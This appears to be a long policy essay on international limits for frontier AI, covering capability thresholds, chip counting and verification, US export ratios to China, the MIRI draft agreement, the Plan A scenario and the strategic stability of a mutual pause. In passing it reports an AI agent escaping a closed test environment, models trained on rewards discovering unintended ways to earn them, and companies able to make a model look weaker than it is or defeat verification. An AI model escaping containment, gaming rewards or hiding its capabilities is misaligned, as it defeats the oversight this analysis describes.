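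The essay leaves out most of what an agreement would need. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh about the principle, since a threshold that a company can't pass without proving its safeguards is a limit. But the proposal does not restrict anyone until somebody names the first threshold.

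OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it measures a model before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve science problems and write code.

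A limit on loss would have treated three OpenAI models alike despite their different scores on the capability index that Anthropic uses. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. Lorica adds that o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149.

OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had set a limit just beyond GPT-4 in 2023, the limit would hardly have slowed OpenAI's progress before the end of 2025.

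Kaplan also worried that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can discover ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit loosened.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used the loss and release date of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict their scores on a capability index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. About 52 percent of the progress would therefore have continued, with an error range of 35 to 75 percent.

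Ivanov concludes that a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies. The effect could easily be smaller, because the developers of the models in the study were free to improve pretraining, and developers barred from doing so would work harder on everything else. Even so, slowing progress by a quarter or a half could be worthwhile if companies used the time to improve their safeguards.

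The other difficulty is comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one may represent a much stronger model than 0.80 at the other. The naval powers had similar trouble with tonnage. An outside body could test every company's models on the same secret text and adjust the scores for how each model divides text into tokens. Ivanov did something similar with text written after the models' training data ended, and found similar results whether the text was code or ordinary web pages.

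A common text would not prevent cheating. Ivanov points out that a model which never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. A company could use a subtler version of this trick to make a model look weaker than it is. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, an idea neither OpenAI essay had mentioned. For now, a company could at least promise not to pass a point on its own scale without better safeguards. That would resemble a unilateral pledge more than a relative limit, because nobody could tell whether two companies' limits were equal.

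### Finding the chips

Counting chips is easier than measuring capability, but the parties would have to find them all. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into tracking new chips, finding existing ones that a government has not declared, and watching what declared chips do.

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could follow each chip from production to the data center.

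Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible secret cluster. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. A search of public sources found facilities that hold only about 15 percent of them, though it was limited to large sites.

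Satellites help monitor large facilities because the cooling equipment is visible from above. The table shows how this changes with a facility's size, and how long each site would need for a training run if its chips achieved 40 percent of their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a shipping container | 9.5 months | 79 years |
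| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual for so small a building | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 7 hours | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one public test, in which a computer program that sorted satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that size. They say this single study does not prove smaller sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may do better. But the test also did not account for deliberate concealment. They write that if a government disguises its facilities, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, though hiding one near the top of that range would be difficult.

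These limits could support an agreement on runs of 10²⁶ operations today, because a site too small for satellites to find would need most of a year or longer to complete one. If efficiency tripled annually, that would last only a short time. In 2.1 years, 1,000 chips could do in 9.5 months what now takes 10,000 chips the same time, and a building with 1,000 chips looks like any other commercial property. A ban on runs of 10²⁴ operations would not stop hidden sites even now, because 100 chips in a container could complete one within a year.

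Hidden clusters would do less to undermine an agreement on the overall balance between two countries. If each side may have 10 million H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 10,000 adds 0.1 percent to a country's total, and one of 100,000 adds 1 percent. A government would need a hundred clusters of the larger size to double its total.

### Checking what the chips do

A ceiling on chips requires inspectors only to find and count them. A limit on training, or a rule that treated civilian and military work differently, would also require them to know what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months:

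- Security features inside the chips could record what they run.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with what the operator declared.
- Sensors could measure power use, and inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work to see if the results and the total match.
- Whistleblower programs could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
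- Intelligence agencies could spy.

The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a government might use a small, loyal staff. The first three could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. For example, chipmakers might hide flaws in the chips, or an operator might write code designed to defeat the rerun.

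Inspecting an AI model also creates a risk of theft that measuring a battleship did not. A model is a file, and an inspector who could copy it would gain the full result of the country's investment. Baker and colleagues therefore favor methods that let a trusted machine confirm a claim without showing the inspectors the model or its training data.

### Whether anyone can cap a general-purpose technology

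Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The same model, they write, can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. In their view, countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement that the United States obeyed. According to the article, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section with the category-error argument.

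The legal brief example is a good argument against limits on use and against any attempt to list "military" models, but it does not show that large clusters of chips are uncountable. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that outsiders can already identify the owners of more than three-quarters of the leading chips without a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China hardware, cloud access and chip-making machines, and they concede that smugglers and cloud rentals already get around the existing controls. Smuggling and cloud rentals would weaken a treaty too, but treaty inspectors could at least ask to see the buildings that house the chips.

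Their objection is stronger when it comes to what a country would give up. A navy that scrapped a battleship gave up nothing that civilians used, and its government saved money. A country that accepted a ceiling on chips would limit its hospitals, laboratories and software companies along with its army. The parties could exempt civilian chips, but a data center can switch from designing medicines to planning cyberattacks by loading different software. The merchant ships that the 1922 treaty left uncounted, by contrast, needed guns and stronger decks before they could fight.

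## Ratios and ceilings for compute: existing rules and proposals

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China. The American and Japanese navies of 1921 and the American and Soviet missile forces of 1972 were much closer in size, so applying the limits set for those forces to compute would demand far more from one country or the other. No treaty yet applies such limits to compute, but the US government has written ratios into its export rules for AI chips, and several groups have proposed terms for an agreement with China.

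### Estimates of the gap

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026) put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between 9:1 and 12:1, without giving a calculation.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which makes the total about 20 million. Epoch AI found that Google and four other American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, or about 14 million, at the end of 2025. China probably had about 2 million, since a report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by then, about a third of the country's total.

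Five American companies therefore owned about seven times as much compute as all of China. If every other chip outside China were American too, the ratio would be 9:1. The smuggling estimate could be far off, since it ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ratio between the five companies and China would be almost 9:1 at the low end of that range and about 5:1 at the high end.

Counting chips by location gives a different result. According to Epoch AI, clusters in the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and clusters in China for 15 percent.

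| What the estimate compares | Date | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, by location | May 2025 | 5:1 |
| Chips, five American companies against all of China | end of 2025 | about 7:1 |
| Total compute, by AI Frontiers' estimate | April 2026 | 9:1 to 12:1 |

Part of the difference may be real growth in the American lead, but much of it comes from the counting method. A Microsoft data center in Europe counts as American by ownership and European by location. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds nothing to China's total by either method. Negotiators who wanted to base shares on existing strength would first have to settle how to count such cases, as Hughes did with half-built battleships.

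### The diffusion rule of 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, listed by the law firm Perkins Coie. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, and the bottom tier included China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Each country in the middle tier had a quota equal to roughly 50,000 advanced chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the quota, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

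The rule also set percentages for large companies that met its security standards. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), such a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. A company with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries. It could have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil, for example, and would have needed at least four countries outside the top tier to use its full allowance of 250,000.

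Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes these "relative shares and absolute caps" as the main way the rule controlled the spread of AI. The percentages kept most of a company's compute in friendly countries without limiting how much it could own in total. China had no share because the rule continued the existing restrictions on selling it advanced chips.

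Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, the law firm Pillsbury notes. The department never enforced the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 16, 2026, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports.

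### The limit on H200 sales to China

The Trump administration then applied a ratio to China directly. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would deny any license to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance.

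To qualify, an exporter must show that the total processing power of a given chip sold to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received. The count runs from when the chip first went on sale in the United States to the date of the application. If American customers have received 4 million H200s, for example, Chinese customers may have up to 2 million.

Besides meeting the ratio, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Officials may refuse the license even if the exporter meets every condition. According to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026), the Commerce Department approved sales of the H200 to ten large Chinese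 technology companies in May.

The stated aim of these conditions is to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States." A 2:1 limit on one chip only loosely protects a US lead of about 10:1. AI Frontiers calculates that the rule could allow as many as 2 million sales and says Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than that. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 2 million of them would double China's stock to about 4 million H100-equivalents. If the United States had 20 million and nothing else changed, its lead would fall from 10:1 to 5:1.

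If the government applied the same limit to all future chips, the lead would keep shrinking toward 2:1. For example, if the United States added 20 million to its 20 million and China added 10 million to its 2 million, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 3.3:1. The January rule avoids this for now because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States that are at most about a third faster than an H100. As American customers move to newer chips, they will buy fewer H200s, and the ceiling on Chinese purchases will stop rising.

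The rule also did not stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports to foreign data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. Sellers now also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get these licenses. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

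### Tying exports to total compute

Some American proposals would tie chip exports to the ratio of American to Chinese compute. According to AI Frontiers, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow sales only while total American compute is at least ten times China's. The AI Frontiers article suggests a target of 8:1 or 9:1. If the United States had 20 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, the US could sell China about 500,000 more at 8:1, or 220,000 more at 9:1. The article also suggests selling only chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in quantity, so that American progress would not automatically benefit China.

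Officials would first have to know how many chips China makes for itself, and estimates differ widely. The Trump administration put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000. If US computing power grew from 20 million to 25 million H100-equivalents in a year, Moolenaar's rule would let China's grow from 2 million to 2.5 million. If each Huawei chip is as good as the company's 910C, which has about three-quarters of the H200's processing power, the lower estimate equals about 150,000 H100-equivalents and leaves room for 350,000 in imports. The higher estimate equals about 600,000, which would put China over the limit even without imports.

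Moolenaar has suggested that the intelligence agencies produce an annual estimate. AI Frontiers objects that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that an error would wrongly allow or block a whole year's orders. Because chips last for several years, the effects would continue after the error was corrected.

### How an imposed ratio differs from an agreed one

An export ratio is much easier to adopt than a treaty because the US government can set one without negotiating with anyone, inspecting a Chinese data center or revealing how many chips Americans own.

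The H200 rule also limits much less than the 1922 naval treaty did. It cannot stop China from making its own chips, and it puts no ceiling on the United States. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because the American fleet would shrink as well. China gets nothing comparable from the H200 rule, so it has a strong reason to build up its own industry and look for ways around the limit. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Biden-era controls had already sped up China's drive for self-reliance, and that Trump's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology conflicts with that drive.

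Chips are also harder to count when the country being limited hasn't agreed to the limit. Parties to a treaty can demand declarations and inspections, but officials enforcing an export rule have to look for evasion from outside the country. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

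A government that imposes a ratio can change it at will. The Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule four months after issuing it, whereas a country leaving the Washington naval treaty had to give two years' notice. Chinese planners therefore cannot count on a share that the US government sets, and have to prepare for the possibility that it will fall to zero.

### What each limit would require at 10:1

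Suppose the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, round numbers close to the estimates above. The table shows what an agreement would require of each country, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Limit | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | builds no more | builds no more | 20 and 2 |
| 5:3, keeping the American level | builds no more | may build 10 | 20 and 12 |
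| 5:3, keeping the combined total | gives up 6.25 (31%) | may build 6.25 | 13.75 and 8.25 |
| 5:3, keeping the Chinese level | gives up 16.7 (83%) | builds no more | 3.3 and 2 |
| Equal totals at the lower level | gives up 18 (90%) | builds no more | 2 and 2 |
| Equal totals at the middle level | gives up 9 (45%) | may build 9 | 11 and 11 |
| Equal totals at the higher level | builds no more | may build 18 | 20 and 20 |
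| Equal cap on each training run | keeps all its chips | keeps all its chips | 20 and 2, and free to grow |

In 1921 a ratio of 5:3 was close to what the American and Japanese navies already had. To reach that ratio today, China would have to expand its compute to six times the present level, or the United States would have to give up most of its chips. Hughes's principle of starting from existing strength would instead produce a ratio of something like 10:1, the same as a freeze would.

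Equality at the higher level would allow China to acquire almost as many chips as the whole world had at the end of 2025. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 18 million H100s would cost about $560 billion. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million need more than 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. At that rate, 18 million would need about 12 gigawatts.

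Cuts would be less wasteful than they look, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than battleships. If a fifth of the original American chips went out of service each year, the United States could cut its stock from 20 million to 11 million in a little over two years just by not replacing them. But its companies would have to stop growing while demand for AI was still rising.

The cap on training runs differs greatly from the other limits. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 20 million H100s could complete about 250,000 runs of 10²⁴ operations a year, and 2 million could complete 25,000. The United States could still do ten times as many runs as China, but it could no longer train a larger model. All of China's chips could in principle complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks, so even the highest threshold in current proposals is within China's reach.

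### The MIRI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, has drafted an agreement with such a cap. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that reaching that point could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council.

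The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations in every country. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could not get near the prohibited level in a useful time. At 40 percent of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

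The agreement would set an equal ceiling low enough to act as a ban on advanced training. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the permitted compute, and training gpt-oss-120B, an American one, took about five times. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would weaken the cap.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI." The United States would lose more of its lead in training than in serving users. It would have to stop at the same training limit as China, but the draft sets no ratio for chips, so American companies could still serve far more users than Chinese ones with existing models. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they think racing is much more dangerous, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human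 extinction would justify stopping. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

### Plan A and the enforced tie

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A. Under the plan, AI would advance, but at a pace the two governments control together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarizes its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

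The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They would move almost all the existing chips into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors could inspect. The forecasters think governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China had 2 million chips and hid 1.5 percent of them, its secret project would have 30,000. The forecasters estimate that a project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

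Private companies would keep training models inside these data centers, under a ceiling on capability. Both governments would raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, and the models would be available worldwide. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling for about ten years at the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own.

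Alexander writes that China would have reason to accept because it is losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor." The tie would cap both countries' AI systems at the same level of capability, but the country that used its AI better could still pull ahead. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. The plan would therefore also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that both countries monitor.

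The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method, and Trump's successor and Xi argue until Xi agrees. The essay points out that governments usually sign agreements to narrow what they might fight over. Kokotajlo's group answered that it would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present. The critic has the stronger case, because a rising ceiling needs a new decision every time it moves, whereas the signers of a fixed tonnage limit could leave it unchanged for ten years.

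The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The critic estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and rare earths. A government that expected to catch up would have little reason to open its data centers to a rival. The group replied that whichever country was falling behind would want a deal more, so if China did catch up, the United States would become keener. That is plausible, but the two countries might never want a deal at the same time. The best chance of a deal is probably when neither is confident of winning.

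### Whether China would accept second place

A freeze or a 5:3 ratio would write China's lower position into a treaty. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They were writing after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal.

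The historical record supports them more on whether a country will accept second place permanently than on whether it will accept it at all. Japan stayed within its 60 percent ratio for 14 years, and the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union in an agreement meant to last five years. Both countries were willing to accept a lower number for a time if they got something in return.

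An agreement could therefore begin with unequal shares and set a date for equality, as Ford proposed at Vladivostok. If the United States stayed at 20 million H100-equivalents and China could add 2 million a year, the two would be equal after nine years. China would have a reason to sign and wait for equality. The United States would give up a lead it might lose anyway, but for nine years it would know how fast China's compute could grow. American leaders might still find it hard to defend a treaty that ended their country's lead on a fixed date.

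A U.S. threat to restrict trade could push China to accept less. Hughes's delegation could make a similar threat in 1921, because Japan expected to lose an unrestricted naval race. But China can restrict trade too, especially in rare earths, so carrying out the threat would hurt both countries. And if Washington keeps tightening its chip controls regardless of talks, China has little reason to believe that signing would loosen them.

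### Whether limits help the country that is behind

Many American critics object that any binding limit would let China catch up. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but advises the United States not to sign anything. The think tank argues that if the United States restrains its own companies, other countries can use the time to match or pass them. It cites the Washington naval treaty, under which the other powers planned their navies around limits that Japan then abandoned. It also cites the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built one of history's largest biological weapons programs.

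The naval example is weaker than R Street suggests. The treaties did delay new American and British battleships, but the limits on fleet totals lapsed for every country at the same time, and the country that left the agreement did not end up with an advantage.

The biological weapons example is more worrying, because the Soviet program stayed hidden while other countries complied. That ban had no inspectors, and one small laboratory could violate it. The proposals for compute rely on inspection and on the difficulty of hiding large data centers, which makes large-scale cheating riskier. R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that nobody could tell a compliant research program from one that breaks the rules. This is largely true of ideas and training methods but less true of chips.

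R Street's point about catching up is correct for an equal ceiling, which stops the leader first. Scher and colleagues do not dispute this, but they place a fairly low value on the lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the lead is that short, trading it for a verified limit on China may be worthwhile, unless a few months would be enough to win a decisive advantage or the limit failed.

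Another reply is that the agreement does not require good faith. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that slowing AI requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. Plan A's terms are likewise meant to benefit each country even if it expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

Limits that keep the leader ahead would address R Street's objection about catching up, but Goldstein and Salib's argument counts against them. A freeze at 10:1 would hold back China more than the United States, and China would probably refuse it. Equal totals might appeal to China but would end the American lead in compute. A staged ratio is a compromise, though neither government has proposed one.

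### What the US-China dialogue has covered

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet on the summit promised talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence," the administration's new name for AI, with the next meeting by November. The two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but the fact sheet did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account, which added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control.

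Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary, include no way to verify or enforce compliance, and would not change the balance of AI power. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its chip rules, just as Trump was leaving for China.

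Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At the wider Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule covers how AI is used and doesn't limit how many chips either country can have.

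Neither government has announced any discussion of a ratio, a freeze or an equal ceiling on compute, and press reports of the meetings do not mention one. Officials could have raised the subject in private. In public, the two countries have argued about how many American chips China may buy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting did not resolve that dispute. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

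## Whether equality would make an AI agreement more or less stable

An agreement is stable if each party would rather keep it than break it. Rough equality in nuclear weapons made arms agreements more stable, because a small lead gave little advantage once both countries could retaliate. Equal compute could make an AI agreement less stable by leaving each country less time to respond if the other cheated.

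### Why nuclear parity was tolerable

Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that if an attacker had to fear retaliation in kind, it would make "relatively little difference" which side had more bombs. Brodie thought retaliation only had to be reasonably likely, not certain. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, Robert Jervis's argument that nuclear superiority does not matter rests on the same point.

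Suppose 200 warheads are enough to destroy a country's main cities. A state that expects 400 of its warheads to survive an attack gains little by adding 500 more, and its rival loses little by letting it. Extra weapons add little value once a state has enough to retaliate. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, call that level sufficiency and argue that going beyond it only signals offensive intent and invites countermeasures.

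*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic as a formula. A first strike is worth making only if the prize is larger than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the other side. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize of at least 122. With a 10 percent chance, it needs one of 9,100.

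The formula also shows where the argument is weakest. An essay from the Hoover Institution objects that numbers stop mattering only if neither side can reduce the other's force. Parity was therefore tolerable only as long as enough weapons would survive an attack. MIRVs and vulnerable silos raised doubts about that in the 1970s, and those doubts have returned. Preble and Ruiz cite a bipartisan commission that said in 2023 that the United States needs a larger or different nuclear force to face Russia and China together.

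### Whether AI has a similar plateau

In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that the nuclear case applies to AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. An AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly, Daley writes, "may offer no comparable basis for restraint." A country that expected to win such a monopoly would have no reason to let a rival monitor its progress.

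*Strategic Preemption* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would dominate the other completely if it kept control of the AGI. The loser could not retaliate, so D would no longer restrain either country. Waiting would not make a country safer either, because a rival that went ahead could still cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on that assumption. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several statements of it, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI rapidly improves itself. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that an AI lead would give a decisive military advantage only if it could defeat nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might do this by locating hidden mobile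 missile launchers or making missile defenses work.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that AI could disable China's nuclear forces, since many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. They also argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those technologies depend more on factories and manufacturing skill than on ideas.

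Recent measurements of released models support them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best downloadable models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put the best Chinese downloadable model 93 days behind as of December 3. Neither figure covers unreleased models, so the real gap could be longer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country with very advanced AI might overwhelm one that has today's models, but not one whose models are only slightly behind its own. They also think military strength may still depend mainly on how many drones and other weapons a country has.

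An economic lead might behave differently. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes 4,000 simulations of a leader and a follower. In 40 to 60 percent of them, depending on the settings, the leader's income from AI reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. That share depends on the assumptions used, so it is not a forecast, and the simulations did not cover military power. The results suggest that the follower must respond early. A follower that waited for a fivefold gap before trying to slow the leader's research and expansion avoided this outcome in over 90 percent of the cases driven by investment in hardware, but in only 12 percent of those driven by AI improving itself.

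The evidence that leads are short comes from years when people still directed most AI research. People who fear a monopoly are thinking of a later period, when AI might do the research much faster. One can therefore reasonably believe that a few months' lead matters little today and still worry that it could matter a great deal later.

### Gan's model of a mutual pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an agreement for that later period, asking how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause, such as the five-year one in Plan A. The model starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country gets from one to the other in 18 months.

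The other country starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes longer than six months to catch up.

A simplified version with constant speeds shows why. The gap starts at 100 points. Each month, the follower's own research closes 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the remaining gap. The follower initially gains 16.7 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But after six months it still has 31 points to go, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. It catches up after 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, also gives 12 months.

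Suppose both countries agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. Their data centers keep growing, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same models as before but twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12.

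To find out whether either country would cheat, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. After subtracting the costs of development or delay, the values are:

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
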